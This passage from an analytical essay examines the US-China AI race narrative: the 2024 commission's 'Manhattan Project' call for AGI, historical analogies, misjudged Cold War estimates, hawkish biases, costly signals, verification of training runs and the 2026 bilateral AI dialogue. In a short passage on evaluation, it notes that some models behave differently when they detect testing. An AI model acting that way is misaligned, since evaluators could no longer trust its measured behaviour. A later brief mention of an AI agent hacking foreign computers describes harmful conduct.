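Some insiders say that the argument works on officials. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers he meets favour regulation until he mentions China, and then turn to beating the Chinese. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Neither has measured the effect. Officials who respond this way may have changed their minds, or may only be agreeing with a wealthy visitor in a politically safe way. Some officials discount what they are told, as did the one who dismissed Altman's claim in 2017.

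Academics disagree about how much the narrative of an AI race matters. Realists would expect Washington to turn against technological ties with a rising China regardless of any talk of a race. Ducci and Lee argue instead that changes in the dominant narrative shaped the American side of the "tech war". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, concludes that the framing owes much to securitisation, in which officials and pundits present an issue as a threat to national security. China's rise and the new narrative coincided, so their effects are hard to separate.

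People who profit from a warning can still be right. Wang had a commercial interest in his, but Chinese developers did come close to the American frontier, and China's armed forces do buy AI. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin criticizes the American strategy but accepts that the competition and the risks are real. Companies' interests also conflict, since Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite chip policies. Officials can't ignore everyone with a stake, because they would have hardly anyone left to ask about frontier AI.

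A more useful test is whether an outsider can check the claim. Wang's spending figure appears to conflict with America's far larger private investment in AI, although he may have meant government or military spending. Altman's claim about a secret project was much harder to check, which made it weaker evidence even though it helped him sell his case.

Chinese officials can also hear the argument. The American AI Action Plan, which opens with the race for "global dominance", came out while Sacks, the China specialist, was at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there complained that this opening made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

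### Counting the race frame

Only a few studies have counted how often writers use the race frame, and none measures what officials believe. In *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at CSET analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number that framed AI as a competition grew, but total coverage of AI grew faster, so their share fell. The study ends before ChatGPT, so it does not cover the years in which AGI became a topic in Washington.

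In a cruder count, Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government on the AI Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. This is good evidence of how OpenAI chose to argue, but without the same count for other companies, we can't tell whether OpenAI was unusual.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched for works that used the analogy and kept only those with recommendations, so the count doesn't measure how common the analogy is. The works frame AI in less military terms than the newspapers do, and tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race.

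### The 2024 commission report

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) gives Congress nonbinding advice on the security implications of trade with China. In November 2024, all 12 commissioners voted for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which made 32 recommendations. The commissioners listed ten of these as most important, starting with a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

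The commissioners asked Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for allocating scarce goods. General Leslie Groves obtained a similar top rating for the original Manhattan Project in 1942. The commissioners gave no specific investment strategy, as Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters.

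The goal was unclear. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Lovely pointed out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that a system only as good as a human would not meet the second condition, so Congress would not know when the project had succeeded.

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter on technology, presents the commissioners' evidence on China's aims. They cite the 2017 plan, an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy, and heavy state spending on chips. They say Beijing wants growth, self-sufficiency, military strength and readiness for a conflict over Taiwan. They also cite Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. This is decent evidence that China wants to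 lead in AI and that its government can run a crash programme, but not that it is running one for AGI. Lovely found that the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendations.

Much of the chapter suggests the opposite. The commissioners found that America led in advanced chips, computing power and models, and that China was "having mixed success". Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman said Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind their American peers. About 50 Chinese companies, including Baidu, were building models, and Baidu's head complained that there were too many and that they wasted computing power. A government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to let 50 companies divide up its scarce chips.

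Chinese regulators also made developers' work harder. Companies had to test their chatbots on between 20,000 and 70,000 questions and submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The commissioners judged that such rules could hold back China's AI.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave the public defence. He told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and added that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was then an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later became an under secretary of state. His first point is stronger than his second, because if AGI would give its first owner a large advantage, America might want it early whatever China was doing. But the commissioners would then have to show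 that the advantage is real and that an American sprint would not provoke a Chinese one.

Helberg may have known more than he could publish, since the commissioners received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. That is a fair reply to the complaint that the public report contains no proof, but Congress and the public still have to take the central claim on trust.

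Later Chinese documents give the claim little support. In its five-year plan of March 2026, Beijing says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a much weaker commitment than racing to build it. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic than the English "AGI". An American who reads only a translation can mistake a sentence about widely useful software for evidence of a race to superintelligence.

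The commissioners may never have meant the line as a detailed plan. According to Transformer, Dean Ball, an analyst who later helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, thought it looked like a throwaway line designed to attract attention. It did attract attention, but by March 2026 the commission's own researchers had turned to a different worry. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the definition of AGI but concentrates on open models and the data that Chinese factories produce, and warns that even successful controls on training chips may not stop China from gaining an advantage there. This is much closer to the image of China as a fast follower.

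### What an analogy does

The commissioners relied on the phrase "Manhattan Project" to make much of their argument. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong explained that policymakers use historical analogies to work out what kind of situation they are in, how much is at stake and what to do about it. Analogies also help them judge whether an option will work, whether it is right, and what could go wrong.

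Khong's main case is the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Many of President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea in 1950. On that comparison, a communist North was invading a non-communist South, other countries would fall if America did nothing, and sending troops would work again. Korea was also a warning, because China had entered that war when American forces neared its border. Khong argued that this explains why Johnson chose gradual escalation over the heavier bombing that some generals wanted. George Ball, a senior diplomat, instead compared Vietnam with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and advised getting out.

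Khong read the records of private meetings and interviewed former officials, and found that they used the same historical analogies in private as in public. This is evidence against the view that politicians choose a policy first and find a historical parallel afterwards. He drew on psychology to explain why officials used analogies badly. People pick a past event that superficially resembles the present, then hold on to it despite contrary evidence. No comparable private records are open for AI, so it is impossible to say whether the "Manhattan Project" analogy shaped the commissioners' thinking or was only used to promote it.

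Each of the usual analogies for AI comes with its own remedy.

| Analogy | What situation it implies | What is at stake | Remedy | Where it fits AI badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A secret race for one weapon | Survival, if the enemy gets it first | A state crash programme | Companies already lead the work, and nobody agrees what would count as finishing |
| Sputnik | A rival's public success exposes complacency | Prestige and technological standing | Money for science and education | One striking product says little about who is ahead overall |
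| Missile gap, as a warning | The rival has more weapons than we do | Blackmail or a surprise attack | Build faster | Software is harder to count than missiles |
| Missile gap, as a cautionary tale | We have frightened ourselves with bad estimates | Waste and a needless arms race | Check the intelligence first | The rival may really be close |

The Manhattan Project analogy is weakest on funding. The project took about 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. The same share of today's economy would be roughly $120 billion, and Goldman Sachs projects that the big American cloud companies will spend about six times that in 2026. The US government could still add secrecy, coordination or priority for electricity, but private investors are already funding the work.

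Both Chinese and American commentators have compared AI advances to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Chinese commentators used the phrase "Sputnik moment" to describe the defeat of China's best Go player by Google's AlphaGo in May 2017, and the Chinese government published its AI plan two months later. The American investor Marc Andreessen used it in January 2025 to describe a DeepSeek model. Congress responded to Sputnik by funding science education and creating NASA, which most people now regard as money well spent. An official who thinks of Sputnik may therefore want to compete hard without expecting a war.

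The missile gap is the strangest of the three analogies, because people use it to recommend opposite things. In November 2024 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, warned of a "compute gap" with China. Lovely was reminded of the false alarm about Soviet missiles that had helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency.

Advocates of a race seldom mention another part of nuclear history, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Moscow rejected the plan. One of the studies that Hatz reviewed concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China's commerce ministry saw Amodei's proposal for a slowdown in September 2026 in much the same way. Hatz defends such comparisons even where the cases differ, because it is useful to learn that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.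 This defence applies to scholars who look for the differences, but a commission that invokes an analogy in two words of a recommendation leaves its readers to assume that the cases match.

### The record of estimates

Critics of the race framing often cite the German atomic bomb program and the missile gap, two cases in which Americans overestimated a rival. They less often mention the Soviet atomic bomb, which came sooner than most American officials expected.

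| Rival programme | American estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | May 1942: German scientists might be up to a year ahead (James Conant, a leader of the American project) | Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942 and never achieved a chain reaction, which American scientists did that December |
| Soviet atomic bomb | July 1948, and again in September 1949: mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 (CIA) | The first test took place on 29 August 1949 |
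| Soviet long-range missiles | February 1960: 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 (National Intelligence Estimate) | About four in 1961, against roughly 40 American ones |

The missile estimate was between 35 and 50 times too high. The Americans feared that they were a year behind Germany in building an atomic bomb when they were at least two years ahead. The CIA, by contrast, underestimated the Soviet bomb program, predicting a bomb almost four years too late. It repeated that forecast three weeks after the Soviet test, before it knew that the test had taken place.

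The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists takes the figure of four missiles from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner, who attributed it to the National Intelligence Estimate of 1961. The declassified estimate, dated that September, gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The figure of four is better attributed to later evidence, but even the higher range was low enough to dispel the belief in a missile gap.

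The mistakes had different causes. Germans had discovered nuclear fission, and American scientists, many of them refugees who knew their German colleagues, assumed that such good physicists would be working as hard as they could on a bomb. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, told President Roosevelt that he had no information on the state of the enemy's programme and had taken no steps to get any. Analysts later worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union could build and assumed that it would build about that many. They misjudged the Soviet bomb because they underestimated Soviet industry and uranium supplies and did not know that spies inside the Manhattan Project had sent Moscow the design.

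An American who concludes from China's talent and chips that it must be racing to build AGI is repeating the reasoning behind the missile gap. One who thinks Chinese engineers can only copy, and so will stay safely behind, is closer to the mistake of 1949, when the first Soviet bomb arrived years earlier than expected even though it was a copy. Toby Ord, one of the authors in Hatz's review, draws the lesson that key ideas would leak to rivals even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, so an American lead in AI would leave little time for safety work at the end.

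The three famous cases show how interests shape a forecast, but not which way officials usually err, since people remember estimates that were badly wrong. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest figures for Soviet ones. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower figures that were nearer the truth. A secretary of defence who discounted all self-interested advice would have rejected the best estimate along with the worst.

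Acting on a wrong estimate can also be reasonable. The Bulletin's article warns against mistaken races but accepts that American scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. Carrying on unchanged was less reasonable once they knew more. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, is the only scientist known to have left the project because of this. Similarly, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the belief in a missile gap collapsed in 1961.

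## How officials read new evidence, and what corrects a misreading

Officials fit each new model, speech and chip order into the image they already have of China's AI programme. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, reportedly trained for less than $6 million, and within days Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in a single trading session, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. The cost figure came from DeepSeek's paper on an earlier model, V3, and covered only what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments. Depending on what they already believed, officials could cite the $6 million as evidence that China had found a much cheaper way to build AI or that DeepSeek was hiding its costs.

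### Why AI evidence is open to interpretation

AI is harder to count than missiles, partly because one system has many uses. As Dodge and Hochberg point out, the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". A busy data centre may be training a frontier model or only answering customers' questions.

Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a well-known benchmark, which raises its score more than its ability. A poor score may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

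Outsiders cannot test secret systems. Until Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, Beijing had no public way of knowing about this capability. Announcements can also be exaggerated. Stargate, an American infrastructure project announced in January 2025 at $500 billion, had spent far less than planned by July 2026, according to Dodge and Hochberg. A Chinese official who took the announcement at face value would have overestimated American computing power.

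Evidence about intentions is weaker still, because most of it is what governments say, and a government that is racing has good reason to talk about cooperation.

### Dulles and the bad-faith model

Ole Holsti's *The Belief System and National Images* (1962) is the classic study of an official who took in evidence of a rival's friendliness without changing his mind. It examines John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti drew 3,584 assertions about the Soviet Union from 434 public documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He used evaluative assertion analysis, in which coders break a text into simple statements and score the direction and strength of each. There were four scales: whether Soviet policy was friendly or hostile, whether the country was strong or weak, whether its policies were succeeding or failing, and whether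 it was good or bad.

Holsti then compared the average scores over time. When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. His judgement of whether the country was good or bad had almost no correlation with how hostile he thought its policy was. He explained Soviet friendliness as something Moscow was forced into, which left his image of the country intact.

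In 1956, for example, the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and suggested that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. He had a point about the economic motive, since Soviet leaders did want the money and labour for other things. But a bad-faith model can explain any friendly act in this way, so no act can count as evidence against it.

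Holsti studied only Dulles, so the study can't show how often other officials think like this. It also relied on his public statements, which he made partly to persuade Congress and the allies. But the Chinese commerce ministry's response followed the same pattern when it took Amodei's call for a slowdown as proof that America wanted hegemony.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows what a bad-faith model does to evidence. Suppose an American official gives a probability of 0.7 to the belief that China will race to AGI regardless of what America does, and 0.3 to the belief that it would show restraint if America did. China then makes a cooperative proposal. The official thinks that a restrained China would make such a proposal with probability 0.8, and a racing China with probability 0.4. The new probability that China is racing is

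(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54.

An official with a bad-faith model thinks a racing China would be just as likely to make the proposal, as a trick. The two likelihoods are then equal, so the probability stays at 0.7.

The gap grows if the official ignores friendly acts but still counts hostile ones. In the table, each friendly act is twice as likely from a restrained China as from a racing one, and the reverse is true for hostile acts.

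| What China has done | Ordinary updating | Bad-faith model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One friendly act | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| One friendly act, one hostile | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Three friendly acts, three hostile | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A mixed record leaves the ordinary observer where they started and makes the other nearly certain.

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each act is separate evidence, whereas three speeches from one propaganda campaign should count as little more than one. Officials also have to supply the likelihoods themselves, so two who apply the rule perfectly can still disagree, because each draws the likelihoods from an existing image of China. A changed belief doesn't always change policy either. An official prepared to race at any probability above 0.1 would still race at 0.54.

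### Two readings of China's 2025 governance plan

On 26 July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It called for international cooperation on AI development and safety, help for poorer countries, and a large role for the United Nations. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Dodge and Hochberg, who write for a hawkish American think tank, see the plan as a trap. They argue that Beijing wants international limits on AI because it intends to cheat while law-abiding Americans comply, and because China is behind and would gain if everybody else slowed down. They also see the new organisation as a rival to the British and American AI safety institutes, with rules set in Beijing. They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section of their article containing this last argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of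 them.

A more charitable official would start from China's weak position, since it cannot buy the best chips. Li's warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies is a natural worry for such a country. Its government might sincerely want common rules and also want to write them. Chinese regulators already make companies test their chatbots, so China's interest in international safety rules could be sincere, although much of that testing concerns political content.

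By Bayes' rule, the plan should not change anyone's view of China's intentions much. Beijing gave up little by publishing it, and a cynical China and a sincere one would both have been likely to do so. Dodge and Hochberg are therefore entitled to ignore the plan, but they present it as a sign of bad intentions. That inference holds only if a cynical China was clearly more likely to publish such a plan than a sincere one. They also leave themselves almost no way to discover that they are wrong. They say that China will join an agreement only if it expects an advantage, and that nobody could verify its compliance, so both joining and refusing would confirm their view.

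### Hawkish biases

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon reviewed the biases that psychologists had documented and concluded that nearly all of them favour hawks over doves in arguments about war. They argued that leaders are likely to find hawkish advice more convincing than it deserves to be, but did not claim that hawks are always wrong.

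One of these biases, part of the folk picture, is the tendency to explain conduct by character. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writers had been told which side to take, they thought those who wrote for Castro liked him more than those who wrote against him. Officials make the same mistake if they take a Chinese company's use of Huawei chips as a sign of loyalty to Beijing, when the company may have had no choice.

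Another tendency is reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because an opponent made it. In an American study from the 1980s, researchers described an arms-reduction proposal to passers-by. When they attributed it to President Reagan, 90% thought it fair or good for the United States, compared with 44% when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of this drop is reasonable, because Gorbachev would presumably not have offered a deal that was bad for the Soviet Union.

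People also take bigger risks to avoid a loss. Most people choose a 90% chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $890, even though the gamble's average loss is $900. An official who sees America's AI lead as something the country already owns may similarly prefer a risky crash programme to accepting a smaller lead.

Culture seems to affect some of these habits. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, Abbe (2026) reviews research showing that Americans tend to favour simple explanations based on character, while East Asians consider a wider range of influences. Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, so considering more influences may not make observers more forgiving. Perhaps this is because the influences Chinese observers consider include export controls.

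A lead in AI may not remove the fear of losing it. *The Damocles Delusion* describes survey experiments in China and the United States in which people who imagined leading a powerful country saw a neighbour seeking dangerous weapons as more threatening than people who imagined leading a weak one did. This fits Qian's experience in Washington, where nobody could say how big a lead over China would feel safe.

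### Overconfidence and good stories

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) is the most recent attempt to connect these findings with new weapons. It covers four biases and argues that they do the most harm under "personalist" leaders, who rule through loyal followers and hear little criticism.

The first is overconfidence. Players in war games tended to overestimate how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. If each government thinks its AI is better than the other's, at least one is wrong. The planning fallacy makes people underestimate how long their own projects will take, but not how long other people's will. An American official with this bias would expect American laboratories to finish sooner than they will and Chinese ones to take as long as such projects usually do, and would therefore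 overestimate America's lead.

Under the illusion of validity, people trust a prediction because it makes a good story. In one study that McDermott cites, people thought a nuclear war that followed a clash between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war in general. It can't be, because the general case includes the specific one. A briefing in which Chinese spies steal a model, engineers improve it in a hidden data centre and Beijing reaches AGI by 2028 will probably seem more likely than the simple claim that Beijing will reach AGI by 2028, when it should seem less likely. The last bias McDermott describes, the prominence effect, leads people to put their own security so far ahead of other values that they hardly consider the harm to anyone else.

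McDermott's evidence comes mostly from psychology experiments and a few well-known leaders, and the article does not test whether personalist leaders are more biased than others. McDermott also writes that no version of ChatGPT had been a qualitative leap beyond the first. A similar claim about AI in general soon became harder to defend, after Mythos found thousands of software flaws.

### Leaders and spies look at different things

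People within the same government also disagree about which evidence counts. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the rival's leader. Intelligence agencies mostly inferred intentions from the rival's weapons, which they were good at counting. Neither group paid consistent attention to the costly actions that theorists consider most informative.

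Intelligence agencies lack the evidence they prefer in AI, because there is no arsenal to count, but leaders can still rely on their personal impressions of each other. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

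Leaders' personal impressions of a rival can be right or disastrously wrong. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped convince him that the Soviet leader was different, and he recognized this before many of his own analysts did. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler could be relied upon when he had given his word. McDermott's recent example of trusting personal experience too much is Trump, who was calm about Chinese military exercises around Taiwan in late 2025 because, he said, he had a great relationship with Xi.

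Wishful misreadings may be just as common in AI as the hostile ones that get most of the attention in this literature. Before Kimi K3, American policymakers took comfort in China's supposed lag. On 20 November Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build their own, and were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He may be right about the chips, but the lack of orders is poor evidence of a lag, because Beijing could have discouraged the purchases whether Chinese chips were good or bad.

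### Doubts about the bias literature

A researcher has to know the right answer, or at least what a reasonable person would have thought at the time, to call an official's reading biased. Historians of the Cold War can consult some of the archives, but nobody can yet do this for China's AI programme. A list of biases also lets analysts choose an explanation that fits their own view of the official, such as the attribution error if they think the official was too suspicious, or overconfidence if they think the official was too trusting.

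Evolutionary psychologists object that many supposed errors are good rules of thumb, such as treating a rustle in the grass as a snake even though it is usually the wind. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer apply this idea to foreign policy. They conclude that quick intuition favours standing firm, while careful thought favours diplomacy. Their evidence comes from an experiment with time pressure, a survey, the texts of American Cold War officials and a study of Reagan. They suggest that the intuition to stand firm evolved because it deterred attackers. McDermott accepts much of this argument but replies that a desire for revenge that protected small groups can destroy everyone in a nuclear age.

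Governments decide in groups, but the members may not correct one another's biases. In three large experiments in 2022, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation, seeing hostile intent and taking risks to avoid losses. Giving the group a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. Kertzer has also compared 162 experimental treatments tried on both political elites and ordinary people, and found that scholars overstate how differently elites and the public decide. This makes it more reasonable to apply laboratory findings to officials, but it doesn't replace a test on the people who make AI policy.

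### Outside review of estimates

Outside reviewers might correct a misreading that a committee of colleagues misses. The best-known American attempt was Team B, a group of outside experts whom the CIA invited in 1976 to examine its estimates of the Soviet Union. The panel on Soviet aims consisted largely of hawks, and it concluded that the agency had been too trusting. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that such a system might therefore already exist in a form that American intelligence had missed. Outside reviewers can also assume that a rival is acting in bad faith, so it matters who chooses them.

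Some governments appoint a devil's advocate instead. Israeli military intelligence set up an office for this after failing to foresee the attack of October 1973. According to later Israeli press reports, the office's head warned of trouble from Hamas in the weeks before October 2023, and his superiors did not act. A leader can also avoid the person who disagrees. McDermott recounts that in 1980 President Carter grew so tired of Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's opposition to a hostage rescue in Iran that he held the decisive meetings when Vance could not attend.

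Other techniques are meant to change how officials think before they commit themselves. Abbe recommends the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. Abbe also advises leaders to slow decisions down, because time pressure, fatigue and fear encourage snap judgements. Training can help a little. In forecasting tournaments run for American intelligence, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that a lesson of an hour or less improved accuracy by 6% to 11%.

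Officials can practice forecasting more easily on AI than on most security questions. McDermott notes that weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they find out the next day whether they were right. New AI models appear every few weeks, so an official could write down how far they expect China to lag in six months, then compare that forecast with independent test results. Officials get far fewer chances to learn about China's intentions, because China rarely does anything that clearly shows what it wants.

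### Costly signals and verification

A rival can help correct a misreading by doing something that a restrained state is much more likely to do than a racing one. Suppose a racing China would take a certain step with probability 0.05 and a restrained China with probability 0.4. After seeing that step, the official who began at 0.7 would lower the probability of a race to about 0.23, a much larger fall than the easily made proposal produced. Gorbachev took such a step in December 1988, when he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, which made a surprise attack on the West much harder.

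Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong distinguishes four ways a signal can be costly. A state can spend money up front that it can't recover, or stake its reputation on a public promise. It can commit to continuing payments, such as yearly funding for foreign inspectors in its own data centres. Or it can accept a cost that later shrinks, such as the cost of research that makes its models safer now and easier to sell later. In Quek's experiments, all four made a signal more credible when the cost was high, and the last did so even when the cost was low. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the scheme to AI and cited Anthropic's decision to delay its first Claude model as an example of costly restraint.

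However, receivers often miss the message. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people who were determined to stand firm were more likely to pay for a signal, but their opponents did not back down as they expected. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that costly signals affected how determined members of Israel's parliament thought an adversary was, but the size of the effect depended on the members' general views of foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. Groups may be worse than individuals at reading signals. In a 2025 experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups began with a higher estimate of the adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less after new signals.

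Restraint is also hard to see in AI, because a laboratory that chooses not to train a dangerous model looks much like one that has failed to. Openness can backfire too, as when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights. Foreigners can then examine what it has built, but Dodge and Hochberg see such releases as an attempt to damage American companies' business.

Verification would let officials rely less on interpretation. Dodge and Hochberg consider it impossible for AI, because computing time, model weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial answer in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors would keep track of those chips. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of the training,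 and inspectors would check that the training described in the log could have produced the fingerprints. A state could then show, without handing over the model, that it had not run a forbidden training job.

Nobody has used such a system between rivals. It would miss chips that inspectors didn't know about, and inspectors would learn little from it about how a state used a finished model. Still, Dodge and Hochberg's position is awkward, because they want Washington to track the same chips well enough to keep them from China. They could reply that export controls work mainly at factories and ports in friendly countries, while inspectors would need to enter Chinese buildings. That difference is real, but it means that verification depends partly on access, which governments can negotiate, and not only on the nature of software.

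### Does it help to take the rival's perspective?

Many scholars have recommended empathy as a cure for the security dilemma. Jackson argues in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* that the security bureaucracies of both countries encourage mistrust and hawkish policies, and that the only near-term remedy is for each side to better understand how its actions can frighten the other.

Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek tested this remedy in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), using parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. They found evidence of the reasoning behind the security dilemma in both countries, and an early summary of the study described it as especially pronounced among Chinese respondents. They also had some respondents consider the rival's perspective and measured how this affected their policy preferences.

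Perspective-taking changed people's preferences, but often toward escalation instead of cooperation. The effect depended on what respondents already believed, and perspective-taking could backfire when they felt that the rival threatened their country's identity or goals. If an American official thinks Xi wants to dominate the world with AI, imagining Xi's view of the world will only make that plan seem more real. Empathy helps correct an official who mistakes a frightened rival for an aggressive one, but only if the official can already imagine that the rival is frightened.

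Other results are mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), an unreviewed reanalysis of Chinese and American data, reports that taking the other side's perspective reduces support for escalation. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, researchers prompted some of nearly 5,000 Americans to consider the viewpoint of China's or India's leader, then asked all of them about a treaty on climate change or nuclear weapons. They describe the results as both encouraging and discouraging. In 2020 and 2023, Mark Bell and Quek tested four other supposed remedies in China and the United States: reminding people of the two countries' economic ties, of nuclear weapons, of the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and of each side's fear of the other. None easily reduced the sense of threat.

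These were members of the public, who had no access to intelligence and no way to contact a rival. Officials can ask the other side what it thinks, so Abbe recommends perspective-seeking, which means gathering information about the rival's view and testing one's assumptions against it. Abbe would also spend more on languages and foreign study, because few Americans speak Chinese and travel between the United States and China has fallen since 2020.

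### The US–China AI dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have begun talking to each other about AI, though they disagree about when they started. Officials from both countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's commerce ministry says the two sides held a first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called the November meeting "the next round", while the American administration described it as inaugural (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue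 'important pathway' for global governance*).

On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release, keeping them under human control, and reporting serious incidents directly. He did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). In Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

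The most specific result is an understanding that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it on television, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would cover more than the November 2024 agreement, in which Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the earlier agreement was in writing. No separate round of the dialogue seems to have been reported by 23 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

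So far these signals have required little sacrifice from either government, so neither has much reason to change its estimate of the other. In the same month, the actions that required more sacrifice pointed the other way. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still expects dialogue to help each government understand the risks, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported.

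A working incident channel would help more than another joint statement, because it would give officials facts when they most need them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. He suggested an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country as a likely trigger, and said each side would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings had more serious harm in mind, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

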